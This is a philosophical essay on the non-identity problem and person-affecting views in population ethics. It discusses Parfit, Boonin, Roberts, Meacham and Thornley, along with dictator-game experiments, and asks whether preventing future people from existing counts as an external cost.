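Parfit's first solution was a principle he called Q. If two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, whoever those people are. When Q is applied to Dora and Eli, the risky policy is worse by 35, the same amount as the technician's negligence. Parfit thinks this is right, and calls his position the No-Difference View, because it makes no moral difference on this view whether the people with worse lives could themselves have had better ones.

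Parfit compares two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise give their child a disability. The other would find women with a different condition, which causes the same disability if they conceive while they have it, and advise them to wait two months until it goes away. Each programme would mean that 1,000 fewer disabled children are born each year. If the government cancels the treatment programme, 1,000 children have a disability they could have avoided, whereas the 1,000 disabled children born if it cancels the advice programme would not otherwise have existed. An evaluator who counted only gains to particular children would therefore value the treatment programme in full and the advice programme at nothing. Parfit judges them equally worthwhile. The children in one group are no worse off than those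 in the other, and he doesn't see why it should matter that one group could have been cured, especially if they never find out.

Writing three decades later, Parfit says that many people disagree and hold what he calls a Two-Tier View, on which we have some reason to avoid causing lower-quality lives in these cases, but a weaker one than if our choice were worse for the people who live them. On that view, the external cost of the risky policy would be between 0 and 35 for each Dora.

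Ordinary language hides how unusual Q is. It is true that Clare's child will live longer if she waits, but only if "Clare's child" means whichever child she has. Parfit compares this with a general who always makes his the winning side, which he could do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A cost-benefit analysis that records a loss to "people living in 2300" is ambiguous in the same way. The recorded loss may only mean that one possible population would be better off than a different one, which doesn't show that any person loses.

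Q therefore shows that the outcome is worse by 35, but doesn't establish that Dora or anyone else bears that cost. This challenges premise 1 of the externality argument, which says that an externality must be a cost to someone, but not premise 2. Parfit came to regret having relied on an impersonal principle, and later preferred his Wide Principle, which compares how much people benefit in each outcome. That principle explains why the outcome is worse in terms of benefits to people, though still without anyone who is worse off.

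Q is difficult to apply to extinction because it covers only outcomes with equal numbers of people. Parfit admits that even ordinary policies rarely meet this condition, and extinction never does. We need a wider principle, but principles that agree about Dora and Eli can disagree about Cal. Parfit notes that Q follows from ranking outcomes by either total or average happiness. In the mixed case, total welfare is 160 if Ann holds back and 115 if she goes ahead, so her project is worse on the total view. Average welfare is about 53 if she holds back and 57.5 if she goes ahead, so the project is better on the average view. We could therefore be completely confident about the nuclear waste and still not know how to judge a future with fewer people.

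Parfit considered the average view implausible. The total view implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with very good lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as the main obstacle to using the total view to solve the non-identity problem.

### Harm without being worse off

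A more direct reply is that the policy does harm Dora, because harm needn't be comparative. On a non-comparative account, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in an intrinsically bad state, whatever state they would otherwise have been in. Its best-known defenders include Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, who takes up the problem in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004). Radiation sickness is a bad state, and the risky policy causes Dora to be in it. If this account is right, premise 2 is false and the policy has a victim.

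I find this the most natural view of Dora's case, but it has trouble explaining the difference between Sarah and Clare. If causing a child to exist with a fatal disease is a harm that makes Clare's choice wrong, it should make Sarah's choice wrong too. A defender can reply that both women harm their children but only Sarah is justified, since she can't have a healthy child. This seems reasonable, but the justification now depends on whether a better-off child was possible, so the harm no longer explains why the two cases differ.

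A benefit can also outweigh a harm. Parfit imagines a surgeon who saves a patient's sight but leaves a scar on the patient's face. The surgeon harms the patient but does nothing wrong, even if the patient was unconscious and couldn't consent. Perhaps Dora's life is likewise worth the radiation sickness that comes with it. But the patient was going blind, whereas Dora was in no danger before the policy brought her into existence. Parfit allows that if existing is not a benefit, nothing compensates Dora for her injuries, which would make her case unlike the patient's.

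Lesser Depletion is harder for the non-comparative account. The later people in that case have lives at 75, much better than ours. They are not in a bad state, so on this account they are not harmed, even though the community has made every later life 15 lower than it could have been in the numbers above. The size of a non-comparative harm is also unclear. The figure of 35 came from comparing Dora's life with the one she would have had without the leak. Someone could still charge the community that amount, but the charge would need some other basis, because neither policy would have given her the better life.

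Even if Dora is a victim of non-comparative harm, Cal can't be, because an act that prevents him from existing doesn't put him in any state, bad or otherwise.

### Rights that nobody could have fulfilled

Several philosophers, including James Woodward, have appealed to rights instead. Perhaps a child has a right to be born into minimally decent conditions, so creating the child in worse conditions wrongs the child even if it does no harm. An appeal to rights would also explain how the risky policy wrongs Dora, if people have a right not to die in a catastrophe that others created for a small gain.

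One objection is that nobody could have given Dora a life in which this right was respected. The rights theorist can answer that it is wrong to create someone knowing that they will have a right that cannot be fulfilled. Parfit replies with the example of a man whose mother had him at fourteen. When a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, the man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*, because he took the politician to mean that it would have been better if he had never been born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have replied that he waived it. Parfit still thinks it would have been better if the man's mother had waited, and a right that the man waives can't explain why.

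Parfit concedes that this doesn't fully answer the objection from rights. People living after the resources run out might not all waive their rights, and Dora might well not. Since she can't consent in advance, it would also be odd to rely on her forgiving us later. But again the objection doesn't apply to Lesser Depletion, because people who live much better than we do can hardly have a right to live better still. At most, rights explain what is wrong when later people fall below some threshold.

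A right of this kind also needs a holder. Dora could hold one, because she is alive when the leak happens. If Cal never exists, nobody is born into bad conditions, and a right to decent conditions at birth does not include a right to be born.

### Accepting that nobody is wronged

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that the other replies try to avoid. Tim Campbell sets out Boonin's argument in a chapter of Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2019). Wilma can take a pill every day for two months and then have a healthy son, Rocks. She decides not to bother and instead has a daughter, Pebbles, who has chronic pain and will die early but whose life is well worth living. According to the argument, an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wilma doesn't make Pebbles worse off, and she harms nobody else.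 An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and an act that wrongs nobody is permissible, so Wilma's choice is permissible. Boonin grants that this conclusion is implausible, but thinks rejecting the argument is even less plausible.

The claim about harm in this argument is premise 2 with "harm" in place of "cost". Boonin's defence of it could therefore help someone who wants to say that Cal can't be a victim. Parfit reports that Boonin finds the risky policy more troubling than Wilma's choice, because it means accepting that a community may kill tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living. Boonin tries to make this easier to accept by comparing such choices with not giving a small sum to an aid agency that would save a distant child's life. Most people think it would be better to give the money but not wrong to keep it.

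Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse if the alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle covers an easy version of Wilma's case. It's less clear that it covers the energy policy, because the safe option is in some way worse for the people who choose it.

Campbell's more damaging objection is that three of Boonin's premises, together with the claim that creating a child can't make that child better or worse off, imply that it is permissible to create children whose lives contain only pain. An existence comparativist could avoid this conclusion by saying that such a life is worse for the child than never existing. Someone who defends premise 3 with the no-subject argument can't say this, as Parfit's example of Sam showed. So the two premises are awkward to hold together, at least for someone who thinks, as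 Boonin does, that only acts that make someone worse off can be wrong.

Campbell proposes a weak principle instead. When there are only two options, choosing one is impermissible if the other would have a significantly better outcome, would not impose a significant burden on anyone and would not violate anyone's rights. On this principle, Wilma's choice is wrong whether or not she harms Pebbles. In the pure case, letting Cal exist places no burden on Ann and Ben, so the principle would forbid preventing Cal's existence if the outcome with Cal were significantly better. But people disagree about whether it is better.

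Boonin's argument, unlike the appeals to harm and rights, applies directly to the pure case. If preventing Cal from existing harms nobody, it wrongs nobody and is permissible. But this doesn't settle whether there is an external cost. According to Parfit, Boonin agrees that outcomes can be much worse without being worse for anyone, and denies only that it is wrong to bring them about. Economists can put a price on an externality even when nobody has acted wrongly. A bar owner who stays open late and pays the charge for the noise has done nothing wrong, but the noise is still an external cost.

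### Do people treat these cases differently?

Parfit says that most people who consider his cases still see a moral reason not to deplete resources. Kopec and Bruner tested something similar in 2022 with a variant of the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?* (Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, 2025) describes their design. In the ordinary version, the dictator has a dollar and one recipient. In the identity-affecting version, there are eleven potential recipients, each assigned in advance to a different amount from nothing to a dollar, in steps of ten cents. If the dictator gives 20 cents, the money goes to the person assigned to 20 cents, who could not have received more. The other potential recipients never learn what the dictator chose.

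The 177 dictators in the ordinary game gave about 24 cents on average, and the 176 in the identity-affecting game gave 15.5 cents. The share who kept the whole dollar rose from 32 to 45 percent. Participants in the identity-affecting game also overwhelmingly denied that giving nothing was harmful, a view that was less common in the ordinary game. Kopec and Bruner concluded that the non-identity problem is likely to make it harder to motivate people to act on problems like climate change.

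There are other possible explanations, some of which Kopec and Bruner acknowledged. People tend to be less generous when more people are in need, an effect psychologists call compassion fade. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota add that fairness may matter too. With one recipient, a dictator can make things equal by giving away 50 cents. With eleven, giving any money creates inequality among the recipients. To separate these effects from identity, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota added a third version in which a lottery picks one of eleven recipients after the dictator has decided. The pool still has eleven people, but the dictator's choice no longer determines who gets the money.

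They recruited 841 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific in August 2022 and analysed the answers of 814. Each person played all three versions in random order. Compared with the ordinary game, dictators gave about 1.1 cents less when a lottery picked the recipient and 1.4 cents less when their own choice determined the recipient. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of participants gave the same amount in every version. The researchers also compared only first decisions, which most closely match Kopec and Bruner's experiment. They found no significant difference in the average amounts, and so failed to replicate the earlier result. They conclude that non-philosophers generally hold the No-Difference View.

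That conclusion is probably a bit too strong. About 12 percent of participants gave less when their choice determined the recipient than when the lottery did, although some of this may be noise. Equal splits were also 2.5 percentage points less common in the identity-affecting version than in the lottery version, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants' behavior in the game did not predict their answers to a question about depleting resources, so the game may not measure their views about future generations.

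Most participants in Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota's study agreed that we can harm future people by depleting resources, and they agreed more strongly after reading a summary of the non-identity problem. This is useful to anyone worried that the problem will undermine public support for climate policy. It doesn't show whether the participants are right, and Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota don't claim that it does, but it is relevant to arguments that rely on what most people believe, as Parfit's sometimes do.

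Every potential recipient in these games is also a living person. Those who miss out could have had money, so they are worse off in the ordinary sense, whether or not they find out. When a dictator in the later experiment kept the whole dollar, nobody heard about it. This is as close as the design comes to a choice that brings no one into existence, but eleven real people still missed out.

Agreeing that we can harm future people also doesn't commit anyone to a particular explanation. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota describe an earlier survey by Doolabh and colleagues about measures against the Zika virus, in which most respondents did not find the non-identity problem morally relevant, either because they hadn't fully understood it or because they didn't think of harm as being made worse off. Someone with this non-comparative view of harm will agree that a policy can harm Dora, but can still deny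 that extinction harms Cal.

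## Person-affecting views on who counts

Someone who thinks that preventing Cal's existence has no external cost probably holds a more general view about whose welfare counts. The slogan for that view comes from Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". In line with the slogan, person-affecting views hold at least that, other things equal, we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to.

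Many people already think this way about having children. McMahan, in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes a common and firm belief that the fact that a child's life would be worth living does not by itself oblige us to have that child. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, rejects the slogan but sees its appeal. If we decline to create someone, no existing person is worse off, so our choice seems to be a victimless crime and perhaps no crime at all. He adds that the slogan is less appealing when we remember that future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable.

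The slogan also blocks an argument for prioritizing the prevention of extinction over almost everything else. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would live another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years, which is ten times what the malaria donation achieves. A natural response is that the child exists whatever the donor does, whereas nearly all the other people may never exist.

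Roberts makes a similar complaint in *Scholarship*, a page describing her work. She thinks abandoning neutrality would require grave sacrifices from very many existing and future people in exchange for a bare chance of avoiding extinction indefinitely.

### Six accounts of whose welfare counts

Philosophers who accept the slogan disagree about which people it covers. Under presentism, only people alive at the time of the choice count. In the mixed case, these people are Ann and Ben, who together gain 15 from the project, so it should go ahead. In the pure case, the project doesn't affect them, so either outcome is acceptable. Nick Bostrom's model of AI timing likewise takes the standpoint of people who already exist. But presentism excludes too many people to be a good theory of externalities. It leaves out the child whom Parfit's broken glass wounds a century later and future patients whose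 infections resist antibiotics.

Necessitarianism counts everyone who exists whichever option we choose, including people not yet born. It therefore includes the child in the wood if she would have been born anyway. It gives the same verdicts as presentism on Ann's project and the pure case.

Actualism counts everyone who ever exists in the actual world. Whether this includes Cal depends on what Ann does.

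Roberts's variabilism is the general principle behind the idea that existential losses have no moral significance. It holds that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that a loss matters only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists. If Ann goes ahead, Ben's loss of 5 counts, but Cal's loss of 60 doesn't, because Cal never exists in that outcome. If Ann holds back, her own loss of 20 counts against that choice.

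One of Roberts's examples shows why she doesn't simply leave contingent people out. A man's welfare would be 10 if he remained alone. If he created a second person to exploit, his welfare would be 12 and hers would be 1. Or both could exist with welfare of 5. Necessitarianism counts only the man's welfare, so it favours exploitation. Variabilism also counts the exploited person's loss of 4 compared with the equal outcome, because she exists to suffer it.

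Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, turns a similar idea into a rule for choosing. A person's peak is the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, counting nonexistence as zero. An outcome harms each person who exists in it by how far they fall short of their peak, and the right choice is the one that does the least total harm. Ann's project harms Ben by 5, while holding back harms Ann by 20, so she should go ahead. Cal adds nothing to either total, because he is at his peak if he exists and an outcome can't harm someone who doesn't exist in it.

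So far, the rule does not solve the non-identity problem. Dora, who dies in the radiation leak, would count as unharmed, because she would never have existed under the safe policy and 45 is therefore her peak. Meacham therefore pairs people across outcomes even when they are different people. The method pairs anyone alive before the choice with themselves, then pairs as many of the others as possible, one to one. If several pairings remain, it uses the one that gives the least harm. Dora's counterpart is Eli, whose life would have been at 80, so the risky policy does 35 units of harm, and the community faces the same charge as the negligent technician. Cal still has no effect on the total, since Ann and Ben are already paired with themselves and he has no counterpart.

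Meacham accepts that one could reasonably call the result merely "person-affecting-ish". Dora could never have had Eli's 80, so it is hard to see how the missing 35 could be her loss. Pairing the two gives a plausible charge for the leak, but perhaps only by treating two people as one.

Johann Frick argues that our reason to make someone's life go well is conditional on that person existing. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises merely in order to keep them. On this view, Cal's welfare would give Ann reasons if he existed, but it gives her no reason to create him. For choices between two possible people, Frick adds the Selection Requirement, which favours creating the person whose life we can make go better. This applies to the choice between Dora and Eli but not to Cal, because the alternative to creating him is creating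 nobody.

The table assumes that we add up the gains and losses of those who count. Frick and Roberts do not commit to this rule, so the table shows what their views imply when combined with it.

| View | Whose welfare counts | Mixed case | Pure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now | Favours the project by 15 | Neutral |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist whichever option Ann chooses | Favours the project by 15 | Neutral |
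| Actualism | People who ever actually exist | Depends on Ann's choice | Favours Cal's existence if he exists, neutral if he doesn't |
| Variabilism | Everyone, but only for losses where they exist | Favours the project by 15 | Neutral |
| Harm minimisation with counterparts | Everyone, for shortfalls where they exist | Favours the project, 5 units of harm against 20 | Neutral |
| Conditional reasons | Everyone who exists, with no reason to create people for their own benefit | Favours the project by 15 | Neutral |

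Person-affecting views differ on whether Ann must go ahead. Thornley calls a view hard if it forbids creating people with good lives whenever this makes people who exist anyway worse off, and soft if it allows this when the new lives are good enough. Holding back leaves Ann and Ben worse off by 15 in total, so on a hard view Ann must go ahead, while on a soft view she may hold back for Cal's sake. Neither view requires her to hold back for him, however good his life would be.

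Person-affecting views seem hardest to accept when creating happy people would require only a trivial sacrifice. A referee gave Thornley the example of a generation whose members will have wonderful lives whatever happens, but who will have no successors unless one of them endures the small pain of a scratched finger. If we consider only people's welfare, a hard view forbids the scratch and a soft view makes it optional.

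### When the choice decides whose welfare counts

Ann runs into difficulty as soon as she tries to use actualism, though it may seem the most sensible of these views because it includes future generations but not imaginary people.

If she holds back, Cal exists and his 60 counts. The project would have lowered total welfare from 160 to 115, so she was right to refuse it. If she goes ahead, Cal never exists and only Ann and Ben count. Their total rises from 100 to 115, so she was right to proceed. The project would be wrong because of what it does to Cal, but if she carries it out, his welfare doesn't count.

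Thornley notes that on this version of the view, called strong actualism, a requirement to create someone can depend on our creating them, and that such a requirement lacks its usual force while we are still deciding. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* describes a related implication, that people whose existence depends on our future choices don't matter morally, at least until we have caused them to exist. That is too late for a cost-benefit test, which has to be done before the choice.

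A regulator would face the same problem when setting a charge. If the charge is 5, Ann pays it and goes ahead with the project, Cal never exists, and the external cost was indeed 5. If the charge is 65, Ann abandons the project, Cal exists, and the project would indeed have cost Ben and Cal 65. Either charge turns out to be correct because of the decision it produces, so the regulator can't find the right one by measuring the external cost.

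Ann could try to avoid this by estimating how likely Cal is to exist. If the probability is q, the project's expected net gain is 15 minus 60q, which is positive when q is below a quarter. But q is the probability that Ann will not go ahead. The expected net gain is therefore 9 if she is 90 percent sure that she will go ahead, and minus 15 if she is undecided. Her determination to go ahead would count in the project's favour, which is absurd in a test meant to help her decide whether to do it.

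Miserable lives cause a worse problem, because no charge can match the external cost. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would bring Zeke into existence, with sixty years of suffering and no happiness, without affecting anyone else. In a modified case, pressing the button gives Ann 20, and Zeke's life is at minus 30. If the charge for pressing it is below 20, Ann presses it and Zeke exists, so the external cost is 30 and the charge was too low. If the charge is above 20, she doesn't press it and Zeke never exists, so he doesn't count and the correct charge was zero.

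One repair, known as weak actualism, judges each option by the people who would exist if Ann chose it. In the mixed case this makes both options permissible, and the verdict no longer depends on what she actually does. But in the case with Zeke it makes both options wrong. If Ann doesn't press the button, only she and Ben exist, and she would have been 20 better off pressing it. If she does press it, Zeke counts too, and his misery outweighs her gain. Yet it seems obvious that she should leave the button alone.

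An actualist could add that miserable lives count even if no one ever lives them. This gives the right answer about Zeke but abandons the idea that only actual people matter. It also doesn't remove the two self-confirming charges in Cal's case. A cost-benefit test needs a standard that stays the same whichever option we take, and strong actualism doesn't provide one. The other views in the table do, although the verdicts of variabilism and harm minimisation can still change when the available options change.

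### Happy lives, miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to create Zeke even if nobody else were affected, and most also think we may decline to create someone like Cal. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. According to this asymmetry, the suffering in a possible life gives us a strong reason not to create it, but the happiness in a possible life does not oblige us to create it.

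In their simplest forms, presentism and necessitarianism don't explain the asymmetry. Zeke is neither alive now nor certain to exist, so both views ignore his suffering as well as Cal's happiness. Thornley gives the example of Nikita, who makes people who exist anyway slightly worse off in order to prevent a huge number of awful lives. If possible people never count, her act is wrong. Since this is very hard to believe, defenders usually count contingent people's bad lives in full but ignore their good ones.

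Variabilism gets the same result from the single principle that a person's loss counts only if it occurs in an outcome where that person exists. Zeke exists in the outcome where he suffers his loss, so it counts against creating him, but Cal's loss occurs only where he doesn't exist, so it doesn't count. On Meacham's view, Zeke's peak is zero because we could have chosen not to create him, so creating him at minus 30 does 30 units of harm. Frick can say that creating Zeke is like making a promise we are bound to break.

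The asymmetry has an uncomfortable implication for extinction, because a long future would contain some miserable lives. Meacham considers a choice between creating nobody and creating two people, one with a welfare of 5 and the other with a welfare of minus 5. Under the asymmetry, creating them does 5 units of harm and creating nobody does none, so we must create nobody. This would hold even if the happy person's welfare were 5,000. Counted this way, a project that prevented both Cal and Zeke from existing would have an external benefit of 30, and a regulator who wanted Ann to take that benefit into account would have to pay her for it.

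Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid welcoming extinction by letting good lives offset bad ones, without giving us a reason to create good lives on their own. Thornley calls views that allow this offsetting soft or hard, and those that don't very hard. Soft and hard views let us create a population that includes some miserable people, provided enough of the others have good lives. Allowing offsetting seems the defenders' only sensible choice. It means that the happiness of possible people can justify creating people but can never require it.

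A version of the problem arises even if every life is good. In reply to a criticism by Michelle Hutchinson, Meacham described a choice between three futures. In the unequal future, three people have lives at 1, 2 and 3. In the equal future, all three have lives at 2. In the empty future, nobody exists. The unequal future does 1 unit of harm, because the person at 1 could have had 2. The equal future also does 1 unit of harm, because one of the people at 2 could have had 3. The empty future does none, so harm minimisation requires it. This result doesn't depend on pairing different people across futures, since each harm comes from comparing a person's life with a better life that same person could have had.

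Thornley describes a similar case and compares it to an early pregnancy with twins. However the parents divide their time and money, one twin could have done slightly better under a different division. If being worse off than they could have been counts against creating a child, and having a good life doesn't count in favor, then having the twins is wrong. The same would be true of almost any future generation, because at least one of its members could nearly always have been better off.

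### Thornley's non-identity dilemma

Thornley argues that every person-affecting view has implausible implications, not just those that favor an empty world. He starts with a case called Just Bobby, in which one can either create Bobby with a wonderful life (welfare level 100) or create nobody. Neither option affects anyone else, and every person-affecting view permits either choice. His argument uses three other cases.

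| Case | Available choices |
|---|---|
| One-Shot Non-Identity | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100 |
| Expanded Non-Identity | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100, or both Amy and Bobby at 10 |
| Two-Shot Non-Identity | First create Amy at 1 or nobody, then create Bobby at 100 or nobody |

In One-Shot Non-Identity, a narrow view permits us to create Amy alone, while a wide view requires us to create Bobby. Necessitarianism in its basic form is narrow. Harm minimisation is wide when it uses Meacham's counterparts.

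Expanded Non-Identity is a problem for narrow views. Suppose these views still allow us to create Amy alone. Creating both people instead would have been better for Amy, given Bobby a good life and left them equal. It seems wrong to reject that outcome for one that is worse for the only person in it. A defender might say that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. But that is a reason to create Bobby alone, and hardly a reason not to create him.

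Suppose instead that narrow views allow us to create both. Bobby then has a life at 10 instead of 100, and the only gain is Amy's life at 10. The total view forbids this, since a total of 20 is less than 100. People often reject the total view because it can require making particular people worse off in order to create others, so it would be odd for a person-affecting view to permit this when the total view does not.

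The remaining possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible option. Then the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, Morgenbesser replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

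This last answer seems to require defenders to give up the least. The extra option matters because Amy could now have had 10 instead of 1. Many ordinary judgements work like this. We may decline to help a stranger when helping would take a great sacrifice, but if we do help, we shouldn't do it badly when doing it well would take no more sacrifice. Thornley objects that Amy's complaint would work against her, because it would require us to create Bobby alone, in which case Amy doesn't exist and loses a life worth living. If we aren't creating Bobby for Amy's sake, and a narrow view denies that we must create him for his own, we seem to be creating him for nobody's sake.

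Wide views avoid this trilemma, because they already require us to create Bobby when the choice is between him and Amy. But they have trouble with Two-Shot Non-Identity. Suppose we create Amy and later decline to create Bobby. Each choice seems permissible on its own, since person-affecting views permit either creating or not creating someone with a good life. But together the choices have the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby in One-Shot Non-Identity, and wide views forbid that choice.

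Thornley illustrates the problem with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both. If permissibility doesn't depend on whether the levers are tied, it is also wrong to pull both one after the other. So once we have pulled the left lever, we mustn't pull the right one. And if permissibility doesn't depend on our past choices either, we mustn't pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left. We would then have to create Bobby in Just Bobby, which no person-affecting view can accept. Defenders of wide views must therefore say that permissibility depends either on whether the levers are tied or on our past choices.

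Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that the string matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies by imagining four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone, even though we could press the one for Bobby alone instead. This is consistent with the definition of a wide view, but few people attracted to wide views would want to accept it.

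A more promising reply is that the past matters. A prospective parent who expects both opportunities is in effect choosing a plan, and planning to have only Amy is worse than planning to have only Bobby. Other theories of rational choice also require people to stick to a good plan when they would otherwise be free to abandon it. But Thornley asks for whose sake the parent would have to create Bobby years later. It can't be for Amy's, because she already exists and her life won't change. It can't be for Bobby's either, unless his good life is a reason to create him whatever happened earlier. On this view, it could even be wrong for a woman to have a child with a wonderful life because, decades ago, she declined to have one whose life would have been better still.

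Defenders can weaken the objection by saying that the wrong lies in the plan. Someone who has Amy without expecting another opportunity has done nothing wrong, and neither has someone who has Amy intending to have Bobby too, then changes their mind for a good reason. On this view, permissibility depends partly on what people foresee or intend. Thornley doubts that it ever does. But many people believe that intentions matter, and this view seems easier to accept than the claim that parents must keep creating happy children whenever no one else would lose by it.

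If Thornley is right, the pure case isn't neutral, and Ann must let Cal exist. But the argument concerns what we must do, and it doesn't establish that Cal bears a cost if we do otherwise. Bobby's good life might make the outcome better even if no one would be worse off without it. The dilemma is therefore a reason to count Cal's welfare, but it gives no reason to abandon premise 3.

### People who divide

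Thornley's other argument tries to undermine the main attraction of person-affecting views, that they avoid extreme demands on behalf of possible people. It uses imaginary cases of fission, made famous by Parfit. Surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in both.

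| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people. If they are, and their welfare gives us no reason to create them, then Anna should remain whole, since 80 is more than 70. But Split A seems much better for her. If only the half that became Lefty survived, she would plausibly have gained another hundred units of good life. It is hard to see how this gain could become a loss because Righty survives too.

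Counting only Lefty, or only Righty, would be arbitrary. One compromise is to count each at half weight, but that makes Split C worth only 70, which implies that Anna should again remain whole. Thornley argues that this is also wrong. Split B is better for Anna than no split, because it would be better even if only Lefty survived, and Righty's existence doesn't make it worse. Split C is better than Split B, because it has more total welfare and divides it equally, so it is also better for Anna than remaining whole.

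The remaining option is to count both in full, like people who exist anyway. But the view then has implications much like those its defenders hoped to avoid. If we add up welfare, we would have to divide people with wonderful lives into enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. Or suppose that humans reproduced like amoebae, each dividing at 70, and that our line of descendants could last a billion years. The present generation would have to make its own lives barely worth living to raise the chance of that future by one in a million.

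Defenders of person-affecting views can blame these results on adding up welfare, or on the rule that we must always do what is best in expectation. Thornley answers that people who count everyone equally can blame the same things, so those views lose their advantage.

The argument works better against that advantage than against the views themselves. Amoeba-like people who accept the sacrifice would gain a chance of survival for themselves, or for people connected to them in every way that matters. Extinction would deprive them of their own future, an ordinary loss that premise 3 allows. Nobody alive continues in Cal, but Thornley says this difference matters little to him, because most of the implausibility comes from the enormous sacrifice and tiny chance of success. He admits that he has no further argument.

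### Roberts and McMahan on why extinction seems bad

McMahan believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and in a 2024 paper he tried to explain why. According to Roberts, who replied in 2025, his explanation is that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, that they matter even though they never exist, and that a good life benefits the person who lives it.

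Roberts accepts all three claims but argues they don't show that extinction is bad. For that, McMahan also needs the claim that a person's loss counts against an outcome even if that person never exists in it. Variabilism, which Roberts now calls the loss distinction thesis, denies this.

McMahan argues from parity. We agree that a miserable child's suffering is a reason, for the child's own sake, not to create them. A happy child has just as much at stake, so McMahan concludes that the child's happiness should be a reason to create them. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the outcome that is bad for them, whereas the happy child's loss occurs in an outcome where that child never exists. This shows that treating the two cases differently is consistent, but someone who finds the difference irrelevant will think she has only restated the asymmetry. Roberts claims only that McMahan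 hasn't ruled her view out, and she compares it to the common belief that parents don't have to have children but must treat well any they do have.

McMahan's more challenging case is a distant planet that we could populate with a vast number of people. Most would have lives at a wellbeing level of 10, but a much smaller number, whom we can't identify in advance, would have lives at minus 10. If the misery counts and the happiness doesn't, we mustn't populate the planet. McMahan and Roberts both find this hard to believe, and McMahan thinks we should populate it.

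Roberts considers each possible person separately to try to show that populating the planet is at least permissible. Each would have a very high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. Parents may accept a gamble like this for an existing child who would otherwise have a life at zero wellbeing, and she thinks we may do the same for each possible person. We may also leave the planet empty. She still thinks an outcome in which some people are miserable is worse than the empty planet, because those people lose a gamble we did not have to make for them.

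This reply is ingenious, but it gives the happiness of possible people more importance than variabilism seems to allow. The gamble is acceptable only because each person would probably be happy. If that prospect can justify exposing someone to the risk of misery, Roberts needs to explain why it could never be a reason to create them. She can answer that a reason can be strong enough to justify a risk without requiring anyone to take it, though this would explain only why we are permitted to continue the human race, not why we would be obliged to.

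Someone who wants to explain why extinction is bad could give Cal's loss from never existing some weight, though less than an ordinary loss. Roberts objects that if such losses count at all, creating enough happy kittens should make up for leaving the kitten in her hands to suffer. She doesn't think twenty would be enough, and defenders of the view rarely say how many would be. One could reply that good done elsewhere never excuses cruelty to an animal in one's care, even when the animals that benefit already exist. Our reaction to the example may therefore depend more on the cruelty than on whether losses from never existing count.

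At the end of his paper, in a passage Roberts quotes, McMahan recognises a problem for his own view. If the reason to create well-off people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If the reason to create well-off people is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible, it will also give people a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. He could add that the heavy burdens on parents may often outweigh this reason, but that wouldn't help when those burdens are small.

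Alternatively, extinction may seem bad mainly because of what it would do to people who exist. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, argues that extinction is a poor test of whether creating happy lives has value, because it involves other considerations, such as the preferences it would violate. The group proposes thinking instead about a world where people voluntarily stop having children. A person-affecting view can easily explain our horror at an extinction that kills people or destroys what they care about. It does much less to explain why someone might still be horrified by Glover's infertility pill, which makes everyone alive better off.

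## Pareto efficiency when the population can change

If we count only existing people, the world with Glover's infertility pill Pareto dominates the world without it, so a world in which people keep having children would be inefficient by the usual definition. This result depends on leaving out future people, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count them.

*Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2006) illustrates the problem with two allocations of a single good. In the first, two people consume one unit each. In the second, only one person is born and consumes two units. A Pareto comparison depends on which allocation each person prefers. We can't complete it here, because one of the two people exists in only one of the allocations.

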